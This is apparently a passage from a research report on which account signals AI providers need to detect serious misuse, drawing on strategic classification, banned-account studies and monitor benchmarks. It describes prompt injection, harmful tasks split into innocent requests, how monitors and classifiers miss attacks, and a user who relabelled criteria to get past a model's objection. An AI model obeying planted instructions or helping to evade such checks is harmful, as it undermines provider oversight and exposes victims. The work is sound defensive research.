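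Hidden intent is a harder case because it can put every signal in Y's district. If it does, the main results don't cover changes to any of the signals. They also don't cover a change in intent itself, such as an influx of attackers, because the theory only considers changes to recorded variables.

The extension also allows loops, such as when refusals lead users to rephrase their requests and the rephrased requests lead to further refusals. Xiang treats the variables in such a loop as a unit and, if none are hidden, identifies a unique smallest set that is both informative and stable. Combining loops with hidden variables requires further conditions.

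### A contest with altered test data

A 2008 contest tested whether causal methods could deliver these benefits in practice. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes four prediction tasks, each with one training set and three test sets. One test set came from the same distribution as the training data. In the other two, an outside agent had manipulated some of the variables. The paper uses lung cancer to illustrate why this makes prediction harder. Smoking and coughing both predict lung cancer, but giving everybody cough medicine would make coughing a poor predictor without preventing any cancer.

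*LUCAS and LUCAP*, a guide to the contest's practice data, explains that manipulating a variable disconnects it from its causes, so the target's boundary can shrink. Brown and Tsamardinos (2008), in *A Strategy for Making Predictions Under Manipulation*, followed the theory closely. They tried to learn the causal network, work out the direction of its arrows and select the boundary that would hold after the manipulation.

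Chang and Lin (2008), in *Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM*, used a much simpler method. They trained a standard linear classifier and ranked the variables by the size of their weights, ignoring causality. They came first in two tasks, second in one and third in the other. The table gives their AUCs. The last column is the organisers' estimate of the best possible score, based on causal knowledge that the entrants lacked.

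| Task | Variables | Unaltered test | First altered test | Second altered test | Best possible, second altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGED | 999 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SIDO | 4,932 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| CINA | 132 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| MARTI | 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The gap between the last two columns, 0.07 to 0.14, suggests that knowing the causal relationships would have helped considerably. In *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression*, Cawley (2008) tried to learn these relationships from the data, using searches for the boundary, for direct causes and for direct effects on all the contest's datasets. None was significantly more accurate than non-causal selection or using every variable.

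Dropping variables sometimes helped a lot. On the second altered CINA test, Chang and Lin scored 0.82 with their four top-ranked variables, while the same kind of classifier scored 0.61 with all 132. They suggest that the four may be direct causes. However, the organisers chose the number four by looking at scores on the altered test. A provider facing a new policy would have no such scores, and on the unaltered test the best number of variables was 64.

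### Changes that nobody designed

The contest's organisers chose what to alter, whereas Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used differences that already existed between groups in real data. They assembled 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups, or domains, and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups.

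They used published research to select two sets of predictors by hand for each task, one with only clear causes and a wider one that also included arguable causes. For unemployment, the first set had 11 of the 26 predictors and the wider set had 21. They then trained about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every predictor were the most accurate in both old and new domains, within statistical error. The causal models also didn't lose less accuracy in the new domain. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes lost significantly more accuracy than models that used every predictor. Five tasks also had predictors that were clearly effects of the outcome. These predicted poorly by themselves, and extremely poorly in the new domain in two tasks, but adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five.

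This is strong evidence against keeping only the causes that experts are sure of. It is weaker evidence against the stable blanket, because Nastl and Hardt did not construct one and it can include effects and co-parents. They also sometimes had very few clear causes to test. In two hospital tasks, they classed only 5 of 7,491 predictors as clear causes. They partly addressed this by testing 500 random subsets of predictors per task. No subset did significantly better than the full set, except in a task about students' answers. The subsets that did better there all left out the skill that the question tested, which almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly.

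Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden common causes can change the relationship between causes and outcome. This happens when an unrecorded variable affects both the predictors and the outcome, and its distribution differs between domains. Other predictors that carry information about the hidden variable can then improve predictions, even if they neither cause the outcome nor result from it.

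A variant of the five-signal example shows how. Suppose a fifth of live-system accounts belong to attackers, who all cause serious harm, and the rest belong to security professionals, who cause none. Payment is irregular for 60 percent of the attackers and 10 percent of the professionals. If attackers come to make up half of the accounts, a predictor based on O alone still gives every account a probability of 0.2, although the true share is now 0.5. A predictor that also uses payment gives 0.6 to accounts with irregular payment and 0.1 to the others. Its average rises from 0.2 to 0.275 because more accounts now have irregular payment. That is still far too low, but further signals of intent would bring it closer to 0.5.

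Reddy and colleagues looked for such shifts in eight datasets of the same kind. They estimated how much information the domain adds about the outcome once all the predictors are known. Seven of the eight estimates are around 2, but the true value can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so those estimates can't be right as they stand. Even correct estimates would show only that the relationship between the predictors and the outcome had shifted. Hidden common causes are a plausible explanation for such a shift, but a change in the outcome's own mechanism could also produce it, and the data don't show which is responsible.

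Their accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions in new domains for two standard learners and three methods designed for such domains.

| Method | Clear causes | With arguable causes | All predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
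| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguable causes. Adding everything else helped two methods and slightly hurt three. A provider could therefore probably trim its list, as long as it kept more than the few signals it was certain about.

Causal selection works in simulations built to match the theory. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (Pichler and Hartig, 2023) simulated lung cancer data in which lung volume was a collider. Adding lung volume to models that used smoking and diet improved their predictions under the original conditions, but worsened them in a simulated controlled trial, which broke the old correlations.

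The size of the change explains much of the disagreement. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal predictors did better only after a strong shift, which is consistent with the threshold of 1.4 in the numerical example. A new reporting form is a large change, and the provider knows which signals it affects, so it makes sense to set aside V and W until their probabilities are updated. Gradual changes in who uses the model are more like the 16 real tasks, where a broad set of signals was the safer choice.

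### When users respond to being scored

No one in these datasets was trying to fool the predictor. But someone planning misuse has a reason to look harmless, and attackers change their methods.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which an institution announces a rule and people then change their recorded characteristics if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. Suppose a lender wants borrowers with a true score of at least 50, and a loan is worth enough for applicants to inflate their scores by up to 10 points. A threshold of 50 admits everyone with a true score of at least 40. A threshold of 60 selects the right borrowers, because only applicants with a true score of at least 50 can reach it. For a broad class of assumptions about the effort and expense, the paper shows how to compute a nearly optimal rule efficiently.

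The stricter threshold burdens honest applicants, since those between 50 and 60 now have to inflate their scores too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proves that in its model any gain for the institution increases this burden. A provider that demanded ever more proof of innocence would burden its customers in the same way. The approach also requires a limit on what people will spend to change their signals. Assuming such a limit may be reasonable for loan applicants, but a well-funded operation might be willing to spend almost any amount.

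In this game, changing a signal never changes the person's true quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses causal graphs to separate improvement, where people change a cause of the outcome and so can change the outcome itself, from gaming, where they change only the prediction. In the five-signal example, an account that stops working on live systems no longer contributes to misuse, which is what the provider wants. An account whose payment becomes regular while its activity continues is as dangerous as before. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem, so a provider has to ask which signals are causes.

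{O} is stable under the new reporting form, but a provider records only traces of the activity that O represents. The logged version of O is an effect of O, and a user may be able to change one without changing the other.

Suppose the provider announces that it acts on live-system activity, and 2,000 of the 4,000 misusing accounts then disappear from its record of that activity. The record now shows 18,000 accounts, 2,000 of which contribute to misuse, so the probability of misuse among recorded accounts falls from 0.2 to 0.11. The record would be identical whether the missing accounts stopped their misuse, which would halve it overall, or changed only the trace they leave in the record, which would leave misuse as common as before. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) similarly finds that a learner has to deal with two shifts at once, one from changed signals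 and one from changed outcomes.

The provider could distinguish the two cases using evidence from outside the record. At the original reporting rates, about 550 of the 2,000 hidden accounts would receive an outside report. But in the population of 11 million used earlier, there would also be about 280,000 false reports on accounts with no live-system activity. The number of reports would therefore not distinguish the two cases, and the provider would need confirmed reports. This is a reason to keep collecting V even while the predictor does not use it.

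### Whether a short list is easier to game

A Markov boundary is kept short, so a user who knew it would know which few traces matter. With a longer list, the user may have more to change, and some of the changes may be difficult or conflict with the user's aims. This is a reason to keep redundant signals, but how much they help depends on more than their number.

Ten scores computed from the same text may all change when the text does, so they offer little more protection than one. Extra signals can even weaken a predictor that adds up weighted evidence, because an innocent reading on an easily altered signal can offset a suspicious reading on one that is hard to alter. Protection depends on whether the signals come from separate sources and how closely each is tied to the harmful activity. A short list of signals that people can't change without giving up the activity could be harder to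 game than a long list of superficial ones. The boundary search doesn't select for this property, because it ranks signals by the information they carried before anybody responded to them.

A provider can publish its list of signals or keep it secret, whatever the list's length, but hiding it can reduce accuracy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) compares published rules with hidden ones that people try to infer. It gives conditions under which hiding the rule increases the institution's errors, because people who misjudge the rule respond in ways the institution did not plan for. This result fits loans better than misuse, because loan applicants on both sides of the threshold adjust to the rule, while most users of an AI model have no reason to think about misuse detection.

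A provider could act on a short list and record other signals for a random sample of accounts, to check whether the list still works. If the 2,000 accounts really stopped their activity, fewer accounts would have a high technique count, whereas changing only the record of O would not affect that number. In the example population, though, the number would fall only from 119,800 to about 118,800. In a 10 percent sample, it would fall by about 98, which is less than ordinary chance variation. To detect the fall, the provider would have to record technique count for nearly every account, which would lose most of the saving the short list was meant to bring.

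## What provider records show about signals of serious misuse

No published study appears to have searched a provider's own records for a Markov boundary. The closest work is a simulation of a provider's logs, with invented accounts and known causes, and a study of 832 real accounts that compared each signal separately with a risk score.

### A simulated provider

Lee (2026) points out in *Inference-Layer Security* that no public dataset of labelled misuse exists. Providers have good reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how much misuse they failed to stop, expose them to legal trouble and teach attackers which habits lead to detection. Lee therefore wrote a causal model of an imaginary provider and used it to generate a log of user sessions.

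The model first draws a campaign's purpose and its operator, who might be a criminal group or a competitor copying the AI model. It then draws the operator's sophistication, which influences almost everything the campaign does. For example, sophisticated operators reuse fewer network addresses and devices across their accounts. The imaginary provider limits or suspends some accounts, and the better-organised campaigns move their work to the remaining accounts.

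Lee trained XGBoost on signals that a real provider could record. These included request counts and timing, noisy scores from other models such as a safety classifier, and comparisons between accounts, such as how many share a device. The training labels came from the imaginary provider's own suspensions, with delays and mistakes added. Lee then checked the same detector against three sets of labels.

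| Labels used for checking | Share of sessions labelled malicious | AUPRC | Labelled sessions caught when 1% of the others trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's everyday labels | 1.47% | 0.313 | 38% |
| Labels confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80% |
| The truth | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99% |

AUPRC measures how well a detector ranks malicious sessions above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the proportion of sessions that are malicious. Although the detector learned from poor labels, it scored close to 1 when Lee checked it against the true labels. A provider that checked the detector against its own everyday labels would therefore badly underrate it.

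This result depends on how the labelling mistakes arise. Lee adds them with one random draw per account, with odds that depend on the type of attack. Real reviewers' mistakes can also depend on a signal such as irregular payment, and a detector trained on their labels would learn those mistakes.

The 0.993 also covers all types of abuse together, including fake accounts and attempts to overload the service. The types closest to serious misuse as defined here are "harmful use", which covers extortion and malware, and "agentic misuse", which means using the model's tools as an attack platform. Lee measured how well the detector ranked each type above everything else, including other attacks. Harmful use scored 0.25, agentic misuse 0.006, and copying the model 0.79. A provider looking for intrusions would have to separate them from everything else the detector caught.

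Lee also measured how much the detector relied on each signal. It relied most on the average number of requests over the past week, then on how widely an account's questions ranged over the model's knowledge, and then on links between accounts, such as shared devices and bursts of registrations. This ranking doesn't identify a Markov boundary, because the measured reliance can be divided between two interchangeable signals, and a provider can't tell from their scores that it could drop one.

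The ranking also partly reflects the assumptions in Lee's simulation. For example, Lee assumed that a session copying the model would get nearly the same safety score as a heavy user's session, but that its requests would arrive at much more regular intervals, so timing will help a detector trained on this data tell them apart. Lee leaves open how much of the ranking comes from such assumptions.

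Because the simulation runs on a causal graph, Lee could have read its true boundary from the graph, as in the five-signal example, but did not. The log is public, and a researcher with the full graph could check whether IAMB or HITON-MB recovers the boundary when labels arrive late and accounts work in groups. This would test the algorithms under more realistic conditions than gene data does, but it would not show which signals matter at a real provider.

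*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) addresses a similar problem at a different kind of company. It combines several data streams with different time scales, looks for anomalies, and uses experts' ratings to produce a risk score. It reports that this method finds abuse ten times more effectively. This result supports combining signals, but a successful combination may still include many signals the provider doesn't need.

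### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting accounts for which they had enough detail. They summarized what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observed actions. The median account used the model for 16 techniques.

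They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines three things:

- the threat profile of the person or group behind the account;
- how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for;
- the observed or potential impact.

Security analysts traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim would score zero under multiplication, although a provider would want to notice that account. Because the components are added, the score can't be read as the probability that an attack will succeed, and Guru and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concerning a case is.

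| Signal | Relation to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Lateral movement (54 accounts) | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832 |
| Technical sophistication | Correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score |
| Number of techniques | Correlation of 0.27 |
| Interface: chat, API or coding tool | No significant difference |

Lateral movement, which means going from one machine in a victim's network to others, was the technique most strongly associated with a high score. Stealing stored passwords and planting web shells (hidden scripts for controlling a server) were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Preparing tools and evading detection were far more common overall, but about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

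The only account that Guru and colleagues discuss in detail had the maximum score of 100. It belonged to a group that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group's account stood out because it had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to standard hacking software so that the model could carry out successive stages of an attack on its own. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so a boundary search over ATT&CK techniques could not select it, however much data the provider had.

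### What these comparisons support

The study contains no innocent accounts, so it can't show which signals separate misuse from ordinary use. For example, 80 percent of the 832 banned accounts misused Claude Code. If only 20 percent of innocent accounts used it, Claude Code use would be four times as common among banned accounts. It would then be a useful signal of misuse, even though it doesn't separate high-risk from low-risk attackers. The same could be true of evading detection, which 84 percent of the banned accounts did.

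Lateral movement, by contrast, points to the more worrying attackers, but 778 of the 832 accounts never used the model for it, so a provider that relied on it would miss most of the accounts. It would also flag security professionals who test networks with permission, and a study of banned accounts can't show how many there are. Anthropic's data are also skewed, because they include only accounts whose activity somebody noticed and could describe.

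The risk score is also the wrong outcome for finding a boundary of misuse. If a search used the score as Y and included its components among the candidate signals, it would select those components and reproduce Anthropic's formula, because together they determine the score exactly. Without the components, it would tend to select the evidence that went into them. Someone moving through a victim's network has a high potential impact, so part of the ten-point gap probably comes from the way the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score before correlating the two, to avoid this circularity, but their average for lateral movement uses the whole score.

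A boundary also requires conditional tests, whereas these comparisons take each signal separately. Suppose that the 54 accounts with lateral movement all worked on live systems, and that another 100 accounts worked on live systems without lateral movement. The published averages fit two very different situations:

| Accounts | Average score if live-system activity explains the gap | Average score if lateral movement explains it |
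|---|---|---|
| Live systems, lateral movement (54) | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Live systems, no lateral movement (100) | 56.4 | 46.1 |
| No live systems (678) | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| All 832 | 46.8 | 46.8 |

In the first situation, a provider that records live-system activity could drop lateral movement. In the second, it should keep lateral movement and could drop live-system activity. Comparing the first two rows would show which situation holds. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points, a ten-point difference between groups of 54 and 100 accounts would be about four standard errors, which is easy to detect. Anthropic could probably run this test on its existing data.

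A weak correlation also doesn't show that a signal is unnecessary. In the five-signal example, outside watching (W) belonged to the boundary even though it had no correlation with misuse. Technical sophistication might similarly become informative once a provider knows something else about an account, such as whether its requests match its owner's stated job.

The labels "strong" and "weak" also rest on different measures here. The ten-point gap describes the 54 accounts with lateral movement, while the correlations describe all 832 accounts. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, lateral movement would have a correlation of only about 0.17 with the score, compared with 0.27 for the number of techniques. Its correlation would exceed 0.27 only if the standard deviation were below about 9.5 points. A provider with time to investigate 50 accounts might therefore select them by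 lateral movement, while one that has to rank all 832 might do better by counting techniques.

The study still gives a provider good reason to record what an account does on live systems and to test that signal early. It is much weaker evidence for dropping any signal, because signals that look useless among attackers may be the ones that distinguish attackers from other users.

### Why the markers may not last

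The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues see the rise as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it.

Better detection and documentation could even explain the whole rise. The odds that a banned account had a medium or higher score rose by a factor of about 2.5. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times as good at catching and documenting such accounts, relative to low-risk ones, the same rise would have appeared without any change in the attackers.

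The techniques shifted in the direction that Guru and colleagues describe. Looking up accounts on a victim's system became 8.9 percent more frequent and automated data theft 6.2 percent more frequent, while attack tool development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. But a provider would also see this shift if it got better at noticing live intrusions. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, so attackers were not simply using the model for a wider range of techniques.

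Future records will be even harder to interpret. Anthropic has used the study to update its classifiers, which now detect the techniques that accompany high scores. The next set of banned accounts will probably show more of those techniques, even if attackers behave as they did before. An analyst who searches the new records for a boundary could mistake the classifiers' targets for the attackers' habits.

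Guru and colleagues warn that today's markers may become common among attackers. If most attackers start to work inside victims' networks, that technique will no longer distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest. It could still become a better predictor of the outcome Y, because checking for a technique used by 60 percent of attackers and hardly any innocent customers would catch far more misuse than checking for one used by 6.5 percent. The warning applies to ranking attackers against each other, and a provider would have to check separately whether the technique still distinguished them from everyone else.

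They expected orchestration to become the new distinguishing marker. Three months later, Anthropic reported that it had already spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software such as PentAGI gives anyone who downloads it much of the tooling that the top-scoring group had used. Anthropic also found that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. A provider that replaced lateral movement with a measure of autonomy would miss some of the worst cases.

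### Accounts that do not match the people behind them

So far, this report has treated each account as one user with one purpose. That assumption fails for several attackers described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, who stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model.

A French-speaking activist built a scanner that searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys. A second tool spread his requests across the keys the scanner found, which mixed them with the rightful owners' traffic. He worked this way for a month. Anthropic linked 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, to his campaign, and he got inside at least 14 of them. In the provider's logs, his work would have appeared as a small part of several unrelated customers' activity.

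A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over the company's keys, then used them to continue his attacks on the company. A follow-up campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. In another case, criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

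A company's legitimate traffic can hide the signal from an intruder using the same account, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company sends 9,900 requests a day, 1 percent of which involve live systems. An intruder using the company's key adds 100 requests, 90 percent of which involve live systems. The account's share rises only from 1 to 1.9 percent, which a new project could easily explain. If the intruder spreads the same 100 requests evenly over 50 such companies, each account's share rises only to 1.02 percent.

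The provider can recover the signal by grouping requests differently. If it groups them by network address, the intruder's requests stand out at 90 percent, unless he has disguised the address as well. A boundary search can't choose the grouping, because it only selects among signals for the unit the analyst has defined. If that unit is the account, averaging may already have hidden the evidence.

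A Markov blanket is enough for deciding whether to suspend an account only if the harm from suspension depends solely on whether the account is misusing the model. That condition fails when an intruder uses a stolen key. The account does contribute to serious misuse, so Y = 1, but its owner is a victim. Suspending the whole account could shut down a hospital's software, while cancelling the stolen key would stop the intruder until they find another.

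The provider therefore needs to predict both misuse and theft. Suppose someone starts using a key from an unfamiliar address. Once the provider knows that the account is attacking live systems, the address may not help it predict misuse any better, so a search for the boundary of Y would drop the address. But the address could be the best evidence of whether the customer or a thief is responsible.

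An account can also represent an organization rather than one person. Anthropic removed a single account belonging to a French advertising agency whose network ran about 70 fake news websites and more than 250 fake commenters. Anthropic traced the websites to one operator through their shared infrastructure. Counting accounts would give this operation the same weight as one person who asked for help with a single phishing email.

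Other cases in the report show why particular signals can mislead. One suspected ShinyHunters criminal claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a record of honest security work would have made him look safer than he was. In another case, a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's employees partly on their politics. When Claude objected, the operator gave the criteria neutral labels and continued the same scoring.

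Most of that operator's output looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic found the operation after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence. In the five-signal example, the investigators' attention to the station corresponds to outside watching (W) and their tip to an outside report (V). A similar operation in a country without such investigators might have gone unnoticed, so the absence of a report means little when nobody is watching.

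One well-documented case can disprove a general rule. The activist's campaign shows that an account's activity need not come from its owner, and the top-scoring group shows that the number of techniques doesn't always indicate the danger. Cases can also suggest signals that nobody had thought to record, such as a key's first use from a new address. They can't show how common a pattern is, especially when a provider has picked the most notable ones. Stolen keys might be involved in one in ten misusing accounts or one in a thousand. A case also can't show that one signal screens off another, because that requires comparing many accounts that match on one signal and differ on the other.

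Unlike the 832-account study, these investigations contain evidence of actual harm. For example, Anthropic knows that the activist got into at least 14 organisations and took at least 12 gigabytes of data. If Anthropic recorded confirmed harm in the same way for every investigated account, it could test signals against those records instead of a risk score. The sample would still be selective and probably small, but the outcome would be much closer to Y.

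### Referrals to the police

Providers also pass some cases to the authorities. Anthropic shared intelligence with them about some of the operations in its September report. For violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of known material, flag accounts or conversations.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.
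3. Specialists investigate the most serious cases and assess the risk against structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

The user doesn't have to name a target, a weapon and a time, because people planning violence may not discuss all three with a chatbot. OpenAI also notes that a message can look harmless by itself but be part of a worrying pattern across several conversations. This is a reason to keep some history, though OpenAI gives no figures for how much the history improves its decisions.

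In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. The figure doesn't show how many of the referrals concerned real plots or how many plots OpenAI missed.

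OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One, as Rijo summarises it, concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing plans to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

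The dates suggest that this case is not one of the 200. Counting back 54 days from August 13 puts the arrest around June 20, so the referral must have come before the third quarter began. The case shows that a warning can get from a provider through two governments to the local police. Because the authorities intervened, nobody can find out whether the man would have carried out the plans.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A violent sentence could be part of a story the model had agreed to write, or an answer to a question the model had asked. Someone who reads only the user's half of the conversation may not be able to tell. If a provider drops the model's responses from its logs because they add little to a detector's predictions, it may later lack evidence that could clear a user.

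Referrals have the same weakness as bans for finding a boundary, because they reflect the provider's own criteria. Referrals would be more useful if the police told the provider what they found. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would collect about 800 cases a year, more than the hundred or so that limited the earlier searches. But a boundary found from these cases would apply to violence, and a provider could not assume that the same signals predict intrusions or fraud.

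The cases that specialists investigate but decide not to refer would be just as valuable. They passed through the same earlier steps as the referred cases, so comparing the two groups would avoid some of the distortion of comparing referred users with the general public. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing any particular figures, so outsiders may not be able to make this comparison.

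Authorities also give providers information. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account data without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. Some of these requests probably concern people whom the police already suspect, so they could serve as outside reports (V) on accounts that the provider's systems never flagged. But police also request data about victims and witnesses. A provider that treated every request as evidence of misuse would become more suspicious of some victims, so it would need to record the reason for each request when the police are willing to give one.

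## Monitoring experiments: what different kinds of signal add

A misuse monitor is a system, often a language model, that reads an AI model's traffic and flags what looks harmful. Researchers who test monitors can decide in advance which cases count as harmful, and can vary what a monitor reads about the same cases. Most of their tests also include harmless cases, which the study of 832 banned accounts did not. These experiments partly test whether one signal makes another redundant, though nobody designed them to find a Markov boundary.

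### With and without the extra signal

To find out whether signal B adds anything to signal A, we have to run the same learner on the same cases twice, once with A alone and once with both. Comparing A alone with B alone only shows which signal predicts better by itself. In the five-signal example, payment irregularity (P) predicts better than an outside report (V) when each is used alone, but only V adds anything to live-system activity (O).

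Even the right comparison can't show for certain whether B adds information, because an extra signal can also raise or lower the model error. Predictions may improve because B contains new information, or only because it presents old information in a form that the learner can use. If they don't improve, B may be redundant, or the learner may have failed to use it.

### Messages, actions and history

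*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, Oxford, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on 6,219 AI agent transcripts. The transcripts cover two kinds of threat. In one, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In the other, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email.

Their main measure is AUC, which here measures how well a monitor ranks harmful transcripts above harmless ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows four of the monitors, all running on the same language model.

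| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC, divided requests | AUC, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent behind all the tasks | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Only users' messages and tool results | Whether the goal is harmful | 0.945 | 0.511 |

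The monitors that scored 0.985 and 0.521 were run on the same conversations and differ mainly in the question each was used to answer. The fall to 0.52 therefore doesn't show that a provider should record actions rather than text.

The fall is explained by how the transcripts were built. Every transcript in the planted-instruction group contains one, including the harmless ones. A transcript counts as harmful if the agent obeyed the instruction and harmless if it refused, so a monitor that rates content finds malicious text in both. In ordinary traffic, very few harmless conversations would contain such an instruction, so finding one would be strong evidence of harm. The experiment shows that the agent's action matters a great deal once malicious text is present, but it gives no reason to stop recording what the agent read. These cases also don't fit the outcome Y well, because the account's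 owner is a victim, as with a stolen key.

Even the monitors that rate actions respond partly to content. Pramod and colleagues made extra transcripts in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful step. On most of the language models they tried, these monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of those transcripts.

The first two rows of the table come closest to testing a monitor with and without the earlier conversation. Both monitors rate the action, but only one reads that conversation. Reading it raised AUC from 0.904 to 0.952 for divided requests and from 0.921 to 0.985 for planted instructions. With false alarms limited to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, the share of harmful transcripts caught rose from 78 to 94 percent for divided requests and from 82 to almost 100 percent for planted instructions. The two monitors' instructions differ slightly, but the gains are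 large. The agent's current message does not screen off the conversation that led to it, at least for this learner.

A provider might not have to store the whole conversation to get this benefit. In another configuration, a language model picks out at least five suspicious quotations, and a second call rates only those quotations and the user's first message. This configuration scored 0.953 and 0.990, about the same as the monitor that rates actions with the full conversation in view. The first call still has to read the whole conversation, so this only reduces storage. Pramod and colleagues also cite earlier work in which monitors often did better when they read less. An ideal predictor would never do worse with more information, so this effect must come from model error.

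Another experiment hid parts of 50 harmful transcripts. Hiding the user's stated intent raised the share caught from 70 to 72 percent, and hiding the agent's commentary too raised it to 84 percent. Stated intent looks redundant here, but the first increase is only one transcript. The threshold for flagging was set on harmless transcripts with nothing hidden, so if gaps make harmless transcripts look suspicious too, part of the rise to 84 percent would come with extra false alarms.

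Two signals can also be weak separately but strong together, like outside watching (W) and an outside report (V). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe replies from Anthropic's models that look harmless unless read with their prompts. They replaced separate classifiers for prompts and replies with one that reads both. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the joint one. The joint classifier's rate is less than half as high, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time if the systems were equally good. The joint classifier also used a larger model to check replies, so the comparison changes both the learner and the signal.

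### The model's internal activations

While a language model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. Because the model has already computed them, running a probe takes very little extra computation. In early work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the main model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

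The study of joint classifiers also compares a probe alone, a text classifier alone, and both together, as a test of redundancy requires. Cunningham and colleagues ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had sought dangerous information, with every system set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. The combination let through fewer harmful replies than either part alone. Adding a second text classifier instead of the probe helped only modestly. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which inflates the results, although equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the text classifier.

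Activations can't contain information about misuse that the full text lacks, because the model computes them from that text, including its own output. The full text therefore screens them off from the outcome. The whole improvement must be a reduction in model error, because the probe detects something in the text that the small classifier misses.

A provider that keeps full transcripts and the model can recompute the activations later, so it doesn't need to log them. A provider that would rather not keep transcripts could log the probe's scores instead, but it would lose whatever the probe missed.

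How useful activations appear depends heavily on the learner. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). One type of probe missed 88 percent of the attacks in very long prompts when it was trained only on short prompts, but only 1.3 percent when its training included long ones. An analyst who saw only the first result might have dropped a very good signal.

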